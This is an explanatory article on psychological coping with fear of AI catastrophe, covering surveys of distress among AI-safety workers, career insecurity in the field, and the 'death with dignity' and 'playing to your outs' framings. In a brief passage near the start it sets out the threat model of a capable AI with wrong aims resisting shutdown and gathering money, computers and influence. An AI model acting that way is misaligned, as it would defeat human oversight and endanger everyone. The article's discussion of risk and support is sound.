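# Coping practices and psychological support for people distressed by AI risk

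## Fear of AI catastrophe and what coping means

AI-risk distress is the fear, grief, guilt or hopelessness that some people feel because they believe advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may cause a catastrophe or human extinction. It is not a diagnosis. Psychiatrists write about the broader category of AI anxiety, which also includes worry about losing a job, falling behind, surveillance by opaque systems and the blurring line between people and machines. In *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a review for psychiatrists, Jo (2026) classifies dread about human survival as one of five kinds of AI anxiety. Jo treats AI anxiety as a stress response that can worsen other problems, because the evidence does not yet support calling it a separate disorder.

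People distressed by AI risk get advice from internet essays, therapists, campaigners and friends. Whether the advice works depends on what they fear, how much they can do about it and what they would count as improvement.

### The danger people have in mind

The case for expecting a catastrophe starts from how companies build AI. Engineers train a system instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, and nobody can yet tell from the finished system what it will aim at in circumstances it has never met. Several companies want systems that outdo people at nearly all mental work, including AI research itself, so progress could speed up beyond anyone's ability to supervise it. A system with that much skill and slightly wrong aims would tend to resist shutdown and gather money, computers and influence, because these serve almost any aim. It would not need to hate people to do this, and *How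 Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the possible routes to extinction, calls "Will AI hate humanity?" the wrong question. Sceptics answer that AI is only software, that it has no body, or that the whole scenario is science fiction. The worry has nonetheless spread well beyond specialists. Even leaders of the leading AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, while President Trump has resisted one for fear of giving China the advantage.

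An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A future in which people survive but never regain control of their affairs would count as such a loss. A person's p(doom) is their own estimate of the probability that AI will lead to extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Two people who give the same number may mean different things, since one may count only extinction and the other any permanent loss of control, and they may have different dates in mind. Estimates also vary widely within the AI safety community, the researchers, campaigners and forum writers who work on or discuss catastrophic risk from AI. Scammell and DivineMango (2022) compiled a list of mental health resources for that community. The list links to one essay on what a 2 per cent chance of apocalypse should feel like, and to others for readers who think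 doom is probable.

### Who looks for help

People who work on AI risk face the subject every working day. Scammell and DivineMango first posted their list in April 2022, after a pessimistic essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had prompted many forum members to write about how to cope with the prospect of catastrophe. They expanded it a year later. Its entries suggest that these readers struggle with terror and grief, and also with guilt, impostor syndrome (feeling like a fraud among capable colleagues) and the question of when working to exhaustion makes sense, which are worries of people who think the outcome depends partly on them.

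Other people follow the debate online but have no part in the work. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, one about the dangers of AI and one about compulsive chatbot use, and used language models to sort them by theme. The models placed 146 posts under existential risk and the related problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. That was about 12 per cent of the posts tallied, though the tally seems to cover only about half of the collection. In one of these posts, a younger user whose anxiety rose after hearing experts discuss extinction described panic about the future, fear for family members and a loss of meaning. The researchers picked this case by hand to illustrate a pattern, so it shows that such distress exists but not how common it is.

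The public encounters the idea of AI catastrophe mostly through the news. Blashki (2026), a family doctor in Melbourne, writes in *‘I think I have AI anxiety’* that most people do not worry about an AI apocalypse every day, but that such fears surface when a story breaks about AI behaving unpredictably. His example was Moltbook, a social network for AI programs that attracted lurid commentary early in the year. By October, therapists were describing more persistent worry. In *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, Coleman (2026) reports that Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, now regularly discusses fears about AI at work, including with clients outside the technology industry. However, Coleman groups all worries about AI together and does not report how many clients fear extinction.

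Concern about AI catastrophe is widespread. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey released in September, 38 per cent of American adults were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival and another 35 per cent were somewhat concerned. People can be concerned about this without being distressed by it. How many are distressed is unknown, and Jo lists population studies of AI anxiety among the research still missing.

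The three groups overlap, and a frightening news story can turn a casual reader into a nightly visitor to the forums. They acquire the fear in much the same way. Jo describes an earlier theory by Li and Huang in which fear of AI has four sources: a bad personal experience, seeing someone else harmed, information about risks, and uncertainty about something unprecedented. Only information and uncertainty can cause fear of extinction, which may be why a single well-argued forecast can frighten someone whose own dealings with AI have all been harmless.

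### Three kinds of coping

Psychologists use "coping" to mean anything a person thinks or does to deal with stress, whether or not it works, although in everyday speech the word implies success. The usual framework comes from Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman, who argued that stress depends on whether people think something important to them is at stake and what they think they can do about it. People who see a serious danger as beyond their control experience it as a threat and feel afraid, but those who see a way to act can experience it as a challenge and feel some eagerness too. A safety researcher and a frightened newspaper reader may therefore give the same probability of AI catastrophe, or p(doom), but feel quite differently about it.

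Suppose that late one Sunday a student reads a detailed forecast in which AI kills everyone before she turns thirty. She lies awake until five, misses her Monday seminar, and lies awake again on Tuesday night.

Problem-focused coping means acting on the threat, which here is the danger from AI, not the insomnia. The student would check whether the steps of the forecast are sound and ask a lecturer who knows the field. If she still thought the danger was serious, she might write to her representative, join a campaign or enrol in an introductory course on AI safety.

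Emotion-focused coping means regulating the feelings that a threat causes. Someone distressed by AI risk might leave their phone in another room at night, ring a friend, go for a run, or make a grim joke about it. Muting every account that mentions AI and telling oneself that the forecasters are cranks are also emotion-focused coping. Psychologists generally regard humour and company as healthy ways to cope, and escape and blaming others as unhealthy ones.

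Meaning-focused coping means drawing on values and purpose to live with the threat. The student would accept that the danger may be real and ask what she wants from the coming years regardless, such as qualifying as a teacher and staying close to her brother. She might also remind herself that other people, many of them better placed to help, are working on the problem. This kind of coping was a late addition to the theory. *Positive affect and the other side of coping* argued that researchers had looked almost exclusively at the bad outcomes of stress, although people under long strain also have good feelings, and it identified a class of meaning-based coping that sustains those feelings.

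The kind of coping that suits her depends on how much she can change. Acting on a problem makes sense if she can influence it. If she can't, as when waiting for a medical result, it makes more sense to keep her distance. AI risk is hard to classify because governments and companies can alter the course of AI, but one student can alter it very little. At three in the morning she can do nothing about it, so distraction is a sensible choice, but it is a poor one on the afternoon when applications close for a course she wants to take. Most people in serious difficulties use several kinds of coping and switch when one fails.

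The closest research on how the three kinds of coping work in practice concerns climate change. In *When Young People Worry About Climate Change*, Ojala summarises her studies of young people in Sweden. A small group played the problem down, and a larger group worried but avoided information or distracted themselves. Ojala sees both habits as leading away from action. Those who looked for information and took small steps, such as giving up meat, felt more capable, but in two studies they also had more negative feelings in general. Meaning-focused coping was associated with both engagement and well-being. *Intergenerational concern relates to constructive coping and emotional reactions to climate change* cites Ojala's finding that the link between problem-focused coping and negative feelings was weaker among young people who also used meaning-focused coping.

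One explanation for why acting on a problem goes with feeling worse is that it can exaggerate a person's sense of responsibility for something no individual can fix, leading to guilt or burn-out. *Meaning making and fostering radical hope*, a paper on young people's climate anxiety, gives this explanation. Ojala suspects the same, and notes that her participants were thinking of private, everyday acts in the years before the large youth marches. *A wise person plants a tree*, on coping with climate change in Poland, likewise contrasts solitary effort, which can deepen distress, with collective action, which may relieve it and give a sense of purpose. Another possibility is that the most worried young people do the most, which these correlations cannot rule out. Researchers have also yet to validate Ojala's model in other populations of children.

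### Four things "it helps" can mean

Somebody who reports that a practice helped with AI-risk distress may be claiming any of four things.

- Less distress. The person feels less fear, grief, guilt or hopelessness. Clinicians can track part of this with short questionnaires on anxiety and depression.
- Better functioning. She sleeps, eats, studies or works, and sees her friends, whether or not the fear has shrunk.
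- Accurate beliefs. Her picture of the danger follows the evidence more closely. Nobody knows the true probability, so the only available test is how she arrives at her own: whether she reads critics as well as alarmists, and whether she changes her mind when an argument fails.
- Useful action. What she does makes a catastrophe less likely or less severe. Long hours and good intentions are not enough, and passing her exams, good as that is, does not count here.

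A person can become less distressed and function better without forming more accurate beliefs or doing anything about the danger. Suppose the student decides, without reading any further, that the forecast is hype. She feels better and sleeps that night, but her belief now rests on what she can bear to think, and she is unlikely to act on a danger she has dismissed. Lowering one's estimate is not in itself denial, though. If she works through the forecast, finds that it relies on a doubtful assumption and lowers her p(doom) from 60 per cent to 15, she may feel just as relieved and also be better informed.

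Overwork has the opposite effects. The student drops two courses and gives seventy hours a week to a campaign. She gets more done, but she also becomes more distressed, because she feels she is deserting the cause whenever she takes an evening off. By spring she is failing her degree, and eventually she is too tired to help the campaign much. Scammell and DivineMango summarise an argument by the forum writer Anna Salamon that, for most people, AI is not the sort of emergency in which burning out now achieves more than working at a sustainable pace.

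Reassurance seeking does badly by nearly every measure. Each night the student searches for an expert who thinks everything will be fine, or asks a chatbot to tell her so. She feels relieved for a few minutes, then the doubt returns and she searches again. Jo points out that such searching also turns up more catastrophic and sensational stories, which can intensify anxiety. It also does little to make her beliefs more accurate, because she is looking for only one answer.

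Functioning can also recover without the fear lessening. The student may still find the forecast plausible and feel a jolt whenever AI comes up, yet sleep seven hours and hand in her essays. A measure of distress would show no improvement, but some therapies aim for this result, and she might well call it a success.

People who give advice differ in which of the four results they want. Scammell and DivineMango describe being okay as a decision to go on living while facing reality directly, "with internal stability and rationality intact", which puts accuracy and functioning ahead of comfort. Jo's goals for treatment are a balanced assessment of AI, a sense of control, a sense of identity and meaning, and digital habits that don't disrupt sleep or relationships. They don't include reducing the danger from AI, which would be an odd goal for a clinic, but a campaign organiser may care about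 little else. Each of these people could recommend something to the student in good faith and report that it helps, but mean a different result by "helps".

### When to get urgent care

Some symptoms need ordinary medical help, whatever the cause of the fear. Anyone who is thinking about suicide or is afraid of hurting themselves should contact the emergency services or a crisis line immediately. The crisis line is 988 in the United States, and Samaritans can be reached on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland. Anyone who cannot eat, has hardly slept for several nights, or can no longer work or study should see a doctor promptly.

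Jo also lists withdrawal from other people and increasingly losing touch with reality as warning signs. A person who is convinced, whatever the evidence, that an AI system is already watching or controlling them personally needs urgent assessment. Believing that AI may one day cause human extinction is not a sign of losing touch with reality, since many informed people believe it.

People distressed by AI risk can seek help without first deciding whether their fears are justified, and their doctor does not need to have followed the debate. Sleeplessness and suicidal thoughts are dangerous whether or not the forecast is right, and any general practitioner or emergency department deals with both. Scammell and DivineMango, writing for people who take the risk seriously, warn that conversations about it can worsen existing mental health conditions, and they advise readers who may be in crisis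 to consult a professional. Blashki considers anxiety that persists or causes distress reason enough to see a doctor or mental health professional, or in Australia to call the support service Beyond Blue on 1300 22 46 36.

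## What strains people who work on AI risk

Few of the people who work on AI risk seem to need urgent care. They mostly report chronic strain: they can't stop working, doubt that they are good enough, and feel guilty when they rest. The main evidence is a 2026 survey by the team of Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement website ClearerThinking.org. He presented the results on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers tackling large global problems.

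### The 2026 survey

Greenberg's team surveyed people who work on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and other causes that the effective altruism community considers important and neglected. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people didn't finish. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosted the interview, puts the total at about 80 in her summary. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

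Respondents picked the difficulties they had experienced from a list, with a median of six. Trouble switching off after work was the most common (68 per cent), followed by impostor syndrome (60), burnout (59), guilt (56) and anxiety or worry about the work (54). Fewer chose loneliness (32), hopelessness or depression (29), relationship difficulties (28) and fear of their own or other people's death (22). Fifty-two per cent said these problems made them at least moderately less effective, and 45 per cent had at least considered cutting back or leaving.

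Yet very few appeared to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression. Rodriguez was surprised and asked whether the questionnaires had missed something. Greenberg replied that those diagnoses describe particular patterns of illness, and that people can struggle a great deal without having either.

In the written answers, one respondent explained that the need in the world is effectively unlimited, so "'I did enough today' almost never arrives". Another had swung between frantic work and deep exhaustion. Rodriguez also spoke to therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risk, and they described a typical course. Many clients are excited at first, because they have learned something important and have a chance to help. Later they live in a constant low-level state of emergency and check the news compulsively, and after some years the stress can turn into burnout. Some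 lose hope as the problem proves harder than they had thought. Others fall out with close friends over questions such as whether it is acceptable to work on safety at a leading AI company, or agonise over whether to have children or save for retirement.

The survey cannot show how common these problems are in AI safety. People chose whether to answer, and those who were struggling had more reason to. The survey also misses people who had already burnt out and left the field, which could bias the results the other way. Greenberg gave no separate figures for AI, so the results combine researchers who expect extinction with campaigners against factory farming. The sample is also small. Even a random sample of 80 people would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points around a figure such as 54 per cent, so the ranking of impostor syndrome, burnout, guilt and anxiety means little.

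### Six problems from a therapist's practice

*6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* (2023) describes patterns that psychotherapist Igor Ivanov sees in his clients who work on AI safety. Much of the list concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work.

- Everything else seems pointless, because AGI will bring either doom or utopia.
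- Nobody knows when AGI will arrive or whether anyone will be able to control it, so the client feels powerless.
- Family and friends don't care much about the subject, and the client feels alienated from them.
- The client has neglected the rest of life for the work and burns out.
- Other people in the field seem so brilliant that the client doubts they have anything to contribute.
- Many respected scientists dismiss the danger, and the client wonders whether they are overreacting.

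Ezra, one of Ivanov's anonymised cases, did university research on transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. He wants to work on AI safety, but the people at the leading organisations intimidate him so much that for a while he does not apply. When he does, every organisation turns him down, and other applicants tell him they were rejected too. He has bills to pay, so he takes a job outside AI safety, which makes him sad. Ivanov uses the case to illustrate self-doubt, but Ezra also faces heavy competition, with dozens of clever young people applying for each position.

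Ivanov's title calls the six problems "specific" to AI safety, which is too strong. When a reader with no involvement in the field commented that he had all six, Ivanov replied that they are not unique to it, but are far more common among his AI safety clients than among his other clients. He gives no counts, and a therapist sees only people who have sought help. Burnout and self-doubt occur in many demanding jobs, but it is harder to find people elsewhere who wonder, as another of his clients did, whether to bother flossing when they expect AI to soon end the world or cure ageing.

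### Fear of extinction or an insecure career

Greenberg's results led to a dispute on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism community. One commenter questioned whether work on existential risk is unusually harmful to the people who do it. The commenter argued that AI safety has recreated a familiar kind of workplace, with long hours, weak boundaries, perfectionism and competition for status, and that people prefer to blame the stakes partly because that explanation is more flattering. The commenter also cited similar figures from early-career academia. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Positive effects of EA on mental health* similarly says that the wider community, like other fields, has both risks and benefits for well-being. The centre exists to promote effective altruism, so it is not a neutral source.

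Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures. Academics have poor pay, too many rivals and little job security, whereas AI safety is comparatively well funded. If people in AI safety are still as anxious and lonely as academics, the commenter argued, something else must be distressing them, most likely constant exposure to the prospect of catastrophe. *Knowing too much alone* (2026), a post by a coach who works with people in the field, compares their condition to pre-traumatic stress, or distress about an event that has not happened yet. Researchers first studied it in soldiers awaiting deployment, and others later applied the idea to climate scientists, whose distress grew as the evidence accumulated. The coach knows of no study that tests the comparison in AI safety and acknowledges a professional interest in the problem.

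The two sets of figures come from quite different questions, though both sides assume they are comparable. The commenter had a chatbot look for studies of academics, and it found the journal *Nature*'s surveys of PhD students and postdocs, small studies in Australia and Berlin, and a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies.

| Problem | Greenberg's respondents | Early-career academics |
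|---|---|---|
| Switching off | 68% had trouble switching off | 78% of PhD students ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Impostor syndrome | 60% chose it from a list | 42% of 302 Australian PhD students often had impostor thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% chose anxiety or worry | 17% of PhD students in the meta-analysis had clinically significant symptoms |
| Low mood | 29% chose hopelessness or depression | 24% of PhD students in the meta-analysis had clinically significant symptoms |
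| Loneliness | 32% chose loneliness or isolation | 24% of 222 doctoral researchers in Berlin were severely lonely, during the pandemic |
| Leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of postdocs had considered leaving over work-related mental health |

People can tick "anxiety" on a list with much milder symptoms than a clinical threshold requires, so the figures of 54 and 17 per cent do not show that people in AI safety are three times as anxious. The fairest comparison would use clinical questionnaires for both groups. On that measure, Greenberg's respondents may even be doing better, since very few of them seemed to have an anxiety or depressive disorder, but he gave no number. Even if the rates were equal, the two groups could be distressed for different reasons.

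Newcomers to AI safety seem to face the kind of insecurity found in academia, despite the claim that the field lacks it. People usually enter technical research through fellowships, which are short, mentored programmes. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of hiring in the field, forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete such fellowships this year and finds that many of the programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. Pivotal, which runs one of them, reports accepting about 3 per cent. MATS, one of the most prestigious, had about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers.

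Winning a fellowship brings only brief security. Bene, who argued most fully on the forum for the job-market explanation, pointed out that many fellowships last between nine weeks and five months, after which the fellow must apply for an extension, a grant, another fellowship or a job. Postdocs are insecure too, but their funding generally lasts for years. Bene conceded that some fellowships pay better than academia.

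Money does not solve the problem, because the field lacks supervisors. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organisations have too few senior researchers to train junior ones. They therefore hire people who can work with almost no guidance, so promising beginners get stuck and there are few jobs for someone like Ezra.

Evidence on what happens to people after their fellowships is mixed. MATS followed up 18 people from an extension of its early 2024 programme about five months after it ended. Six were doing independent research and three were unemployed, and MATS considers a lack of funding and colleagues a high risk to people's well-being. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay examined the profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes. About 11 per cent had gone on to another fellowship, and roughly 80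 per cent still worked in AI safety. Clay estimated the 80 per cent figure quickly by eye, and he may have missed some repeat fellowships because people tend to leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, most respondents also worked for AI safety organisations, though MATS treats the result as an upper bound because successful alumni were more likely to reply. Most people who complete a leading fellowship seem to stay in the field, though some may be moving from one temporary post to the next.

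Far more people apply to work on AI safety than are accepted. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that chance plays a considerable part in who gets in, since reviewers have little time for each application and even the best selection methods predict performance only moderately well. Applicants rarely learn this from their rejection letters. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026), which draws on letters from more than twenty organisations, reports that many send the same letter to applicants who narrowly missed a place and those who had no chance. Based on first-hand experience of receiving a fair number of these letters, it describes them as extremely discouraging, enough to make some people give up on the field. Several rejections in a row are weak evidence that an applicant lacks ability, but applicants who already feel like frauds will probably take them as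 proof.

Career insecurity can therefore explain much of the self-doubt and some of the overwork. It does not explain fear of death, and it only partly explains guilt, because a person with a permanent contract can still feel that more people will die each time they take an evening off. Greenberg's respondents already worked in their fields, and he did not report how many were on short contracts. Fear of death was the least common problem he reported, which is some evidence against the risk of extinction being the main source of strain. But belief in such high stakes could still contribute to the more common problems. Someone who thinks the next few years will decide humanity's future has a reason most academics lack to answer messages at midnight. The same belief may also lead people to accept an insecure career in the first place, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

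A better survey could separate the effects of moral urgency, fear of extinction and the job market. Researchers would give the same questionnaire to people in AI safety, people in animal welfare and doctoral students in machine learning, and record each person's type of contract and p(doom). If people in animal welfare reported as much guilt and exhaustion as people in AI safety, the cause would more likely be moral urgency in general than fear of extinction. If people on short contracts were much worse off than permanent colleagues with the same p(doom), the job market would be a likely cause.

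### What kind of support would fit

If the subject itself is what strains people, they need help from someone who understands it. The coach's clients say that when they try to talk about their work, they either spend twenty minutes explaining the technical background or are immediately reassured that somebody must have the problem under control. Peer groups and networks of specialist therapists are meant to spare them both.

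If the strain comes mainly from how the field employs people, funders and employers could relieve much of it. They could offer longer grants and contracts, train managers, stop admiring people for overwork and tell applicants how close they came. After its follow-up, MATS planned more career coaching, including backup plans for fellows whose first choice falls through. The commenter who compared the field with academia hoped that AI safety could borrow well-tested measures from it. Someone replied that universities have known about their own mental health crisis for decades without solving it.

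Greenberg also found that, among people who had tried each remedy, therapy, medication, and talking to friends and family were most often called the most helpful. Some respondents said the work itself had eased their anxiety. None of these three remedies is specific to AI safety, although Greenberg did not say how much the therapists knew about the field. Many respondents said they would advise a newcomer like themselves to work at a sustainable pace, have friends outside the field, and act on early signs of burnout, such as poor sleep or fading motivation.

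## Working on AI risk while expecting failure: "death with dignity" and "playing to your outs"

People can lose motivation because of their beliefs as well as from burnout. A researcher who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone may see little point in trying to prevent it. Since 2022, writers in the AI safety community have proposed several ways to think about very bad odds that would let people keep working without fooling themselves. Two of them, "death with dignity" and "playing to your outs", have become catchphrases.

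### Yudkowsky's proposal

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced in the title of an essay on the forum LessWrong that MIRI had a new "death with dignity" strategy. He wrote that nobody knew how to make a very powerful AI system safe, that no existing plan would work, and that humanity would not even put up much of a fight. He also saw that this belief weakened people's motivation. If the chance of survival is close to zero, doubling it leaves it close to zero, so even excellent work feels pointless.

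He proposed that people aim for something they could achieve, which was to help humanity die with slightly more dignity than it otherwise would. He thought it more dignified for a company's managers to go ahead after researchers had warned them than for nobody to have been able to give a warning. He judged MIRI the same way. It had failed, but he thought it would have been sadder to reach the end wondering whether the problem would have been easy if anyone had tried.

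Yudkowsky used "death with dignity" to argue against giving up, which is nearly the opposite of its usual meaning, that terminally ill patients choose how and when to die. He wrote that giving up would do nothing for humanity's chances, and that anyone who fights a little longer dies with a little more dignity. But he felt entitled to try a little less hard than before, because he had worked hardest when survival looked about as likely as not and had partly burnt himself out.

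A short forum summary, *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, explains why Yudkowsky chose to change the goal. A discouraged person could try to change her psychology so that a tiny chance motivates her as much as a large one, but few people manage this. She could persuade herself that some plan will probably succeed, but beliefs are connected, so a false one will lead her to make bad predictions and decisions elsewhere. Or she could stop aiming for survival, which humanity either achieves or doesn't, and aim to improve the odds, which she can do a little at a time. He thought changing the goal would distort her decisions less than changing her beliefs.

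Because of the date, readers argued about how much of this he meant. A colleague at MIRI replied, in a comment that Yudkowsky endorsed, that the jokes were the title and the closing exchange, where a reader asks whether the essay is an April Fool's joke and Yudkowsky says of course it is. The pessimism and the advice were sincere, though "0%" was a loose way of writing a very small number. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and it did not require its researchers to share Yudkowsky's forecast or his way of motivating himself. When the colleague surveyed them a year earlier, only five replied, with estimates of the risk from 66 to 98 per cent. MIRI was still working on the problem in 2024, though it had changed its plans and expected to give policy and public communication priority over research.

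### What a bit of dignity measures

Yudkowsky gave dignity a unit, the bit, and measured it on the log odds of humanity's survival. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction, so a 1 per cent chance of survival means odds of 1 to 99. Each doubling of the odds adds one bit. If the chance of survival rises from p to q, the gain is:

bits gained = log₂ [ q/(1 − q) ÷ p/(1 − p) ]

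| Chance of survival | Gain in percentage points | Odds multiply by | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1 | 2.02 | 1.01 |
| 50% to 51% | 1 | 1.04 | 0.06 |
| 50% to 67% | 17 | 2.03 | 1.02 |

Yudkowsky measures dignity in log odds because he pictures success as an S-shaped curve, with the chance of survival rising as the world does more to deserve it. A little more progress raises the chance noticeably in the middle of the curve but barely at the bottom. Log odds turn the curve into a straight line, so equal progress counts equally wherever humanity starts. A researcher who can't get excited about raising the chance of survival from 1 per cent to 2 can tell herself that she has helped to double the odds.

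Measuring progress in bits also helps people who disagree about the danger talk to each other. One of Yudkowsky's readers compared the situation to swimming for shore after a plane crash. An optimist thinks the shore is a few miles west and a pessimist thinks it is a thousand miles west. They disagree about whether they will live, but they can agree on how far they have swum and which way to go. Another reader, who rejected most of the essay's factual claims, put the risk of doom at 20 per cent and imagined a research breakthrough that would halve it. The same breakthrough might lower Yudkowsky's estimate only from 99 per cent to 98. The first reduction is ten percentage points and the second is one, but they are equal to similar numbers of bits, 1.17 and 1.01.

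However, people ultimately care about the probability of survival, and bits can be a poor guide to it. When one person has a settled estimate of that probability and knows what each project would achieve, the project that raises it most also earns the most bits. The two measures can disagree when the estimate is uncertain. Suppose a funder thinks humanity's chance of survival is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 50 per cent. One project would raise the chance from 1 per cent to 2 per cent in the first case but do nothing in the second. Another would raise it from 50 per cent to 52 per cent in the second case but do nothing in the first. Averaged over both cases, the first project earns almost nine times as many bits, but the second adds twice as much to the chance of survival (one percentage point against half a point).

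Another commenter found a similar problem with gambles. A plan that is equally likely to leave humanity with a 0.1 per cent or a 1 per cent chance of survival gives it a 0.55 per cent chance overall, which is better than a certain 0.5 per cent. But the plan's average log odds match those of a certain 0.32 per cent, so someone maximising dignity would choose the certain 0.5 per cent. Such a person might even avoid finding out how bad things are, because splitting one estimate into a better and a worse one lowers the average log odds.

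Yudkowsky replied that bits are meant for the short term. A gambler who expects many more bets should not stake everything on a 51 per cent chance of doubling her money, because if she loses she can't play again. Similarly, he would pursue gains in bits while survival is very unlikely and more opportunities are coming, but in the long run he would aim for the probability of survival itself. So bits are a reasonable way for a researcher to judge her own month's work, but a funder choosing between the two projects above should use percentage points.

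Standard decision theory holds that a given change in the risk of a bad outcome matters equally whatever the initial risk. In *Gambling with Death*, Stefánsson (2017) argues that this rule is too strict and that a rational person may care about the starting level. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that raising the chance of survival from 1 to 2 per cent is worth nearly 18 times as much as raising it from 50 to 51 per cent, which is what counting in bits implies.

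### Ladish's alternative

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, the AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish (2022) accepted Yudkowsky's pessimism for the sake of argument, along with the aim of improving the odds. But he objected to the image of "death with dignity", because when he searched for the phrase online, the top results were about terminally ill people ending their lives, which he did not find inspiring.

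He took his alternative from the card game Magic: The Gathering. An out is a card that would give a losing player a chance to win if she drew it, or if her opponent failed to draw it. Suppose a player will lose next turn unless she draws one of two cards from the twenty left in her deck. If she plays cautiously to limit the damage, she may last a turn longer and then lose. So she plans her whole turn around drawing one of those two, although she knows that nine times out of ten she won't.

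For AI, an out might be a technical method that works, a few exceptionally talented researchers, or a policy that slows the race between companies and gives everyone more time. Ladish advised people who couldn't think of an out to look for one. He admitted in the comments that he knew of none and was working on things an out would probably require. He thought his advice and Yudkowsky's led to the same work. But he wanted to feel like the card player, whom he imagined as careful and engaged, rather than the dying patient, whom he imagined as peaceful and no longer fighting.

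A researcher can turn this idea into a calculation. Suppose she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that humanity is doomed and a 10 per cent chance that it is safe, whatever anyone does. In the remaining 20 per cent of possible worlds, the outcome depends on what people do, and humanity survives in 30 per cent of those worlds. Her team's project would raise this to 35 per cent.

Without the project: 10% + (20% × 30%) = 16%

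With the project: 10% + (20% × 35%) = 17%

The project adds one percentage point to humanity's chance of survival. When she compares it with other projects, she can ignore the worlds that are doomed or safe anyway, because nothing she does will change the outcome there. She can reason like this and still think extinction is 83 per cent likely.

She does have to count what she gives up for the work. If that includes her evenings and her friends, she loses them in the 80 per cent of worlds where the project makes no difference as well as in the 20 per cent where it might. The calculation can therefore help her choose a project, but it doesn't show that she should work seventy hours a week. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025), an essay by a parent who thinks catastrophe very likely, relays the idea of a bargain between a person's selves in different possible worlds. They work harder in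 the worlds where effort has more effect, and in return they spend more time on hobbies in the others. Yudkowsky's decision to ease off follows much the same logic, though that logic depends on being able to tell which kind of world one is in.

If a thousand equally useful people bring about the one-point gain, each adds a thousandth of a point, or one chance in 100,000, which is too small for any of them to notice. But with more than eight billion people alive, one chance in 100,000 of saving everyone is worth about 80,000 lives on average. Some people find a figure like this inspiring, but it may worsen the guilt that others already feel about resting. The figure also depends on invented probabilities, and when the effects are this small it is easy to be wrong about whether a project helps at all.

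### Rash plans

In the comments on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Joe Collman objected that a Magic player knows which cards are in her deck, but nobody has a comparable list of outs for AI. He argued that people who can think of only one out will feel that they are playing to their outs while they ruin others they never noticed. He suggested that, before using the framing, they imagine somebody screaming at them that they do not know all their outs, until they believe it.

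Suppose the researcher in the example becomes convinced that only a shock can save humanity, and considers faking evidence of an AI disaster to frighten governments into acting. The plan's assumptions hold in 2 per cent of all possible worlds, where it would raise the chance of survival by ten percentage points. In the other worlds where the outcome is open, which make up 18 per cent of the total, journalists expose the fake, people stop believing honest warnings, and the chance of survival falls by two percentage points.

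(2% × 10 points) − (18% × 2 points) = 0.20 − 0.36 = −0.16 points

Overall, the plan lowers humanity's chance of survival from 16 per cent to 15.84. The researcher won't see this if she thinks only about the worlds where her assumptions hold, because in those worlds the plan looks like the best idea anyone has had. Damage of slightly more than one point in the other worlds would be enough to cancel out the gain.

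Yudkowsky had warned about this kind of reasoning, saying that desperate people assume whatever their favourite plan needs because they think everyone will die otherwise, and that they usually make more than one such assumption. If a plan needs three independent assumptions, each with a one-in-ten chance of being true, it has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of working. He wanted people to keep reasoning from what they believe is true, even if it is sad.

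He also told them to keep their ordinary morals. They should not lie to keep the public calm or to raise money, because then nobody could rely on what well-meaning people say, and those people would find it much harder to cooperate if a real opportunity came. Some people, when asked to consider the consequences of robbing a bank for charity, think of the poor people it would help and overlook the wider damage. He advised people who reason this way to stop calculating and trust their intuitions about good and bad behaviour. "Dignity" appealed partly because it gave the right answer without calculation, since most people can tell at once that a fraud or a public panic is undignified.

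In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky applies the warning to violence. He argues that attacking a company or a researcher would not save the world, because others would take over the work. Stopping 5 per cent of AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly, rather than save 5 per cent of the people. He thinks only an international ban enforced by governments everywhere could prevent extinction, and that violence by individuals would frighten people and lose their sympathy. Desperation does not make a harmful act useful, he writes, just as killing puppies won't cure a child's terminal cancer, however certain the parents are of the diagnosis.

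Ladish agreed that most violent or reckless plans are stupid and unlikely to work, and he was frustrated that readers expected him to add a warning against them. He thought the shortage of people trying to come up with good plans was a bigger problem than the dangerous plans, and that people drawn to destructive schemes tend to carry them out badly. Collman expected the essay to do most readers good, but answered that it would take only a few readers going wrong to do serious harm, because doing enormous damage is much easier than solving the problem. Collman's point is a good reason to include the warning every time, even if it is tiresome.

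Other critics worried about less dramatic mistakes. One commenter noted that any win in a card game is better than a loss, whereas in life an out can be too small to justify a painful sacrifice. The sacrifice might be worthwhile if it improved humanity's chances by two percentage points, but not by 0.02. Another commenter imagined a hundred people getting in one another's way as each played to a different out.

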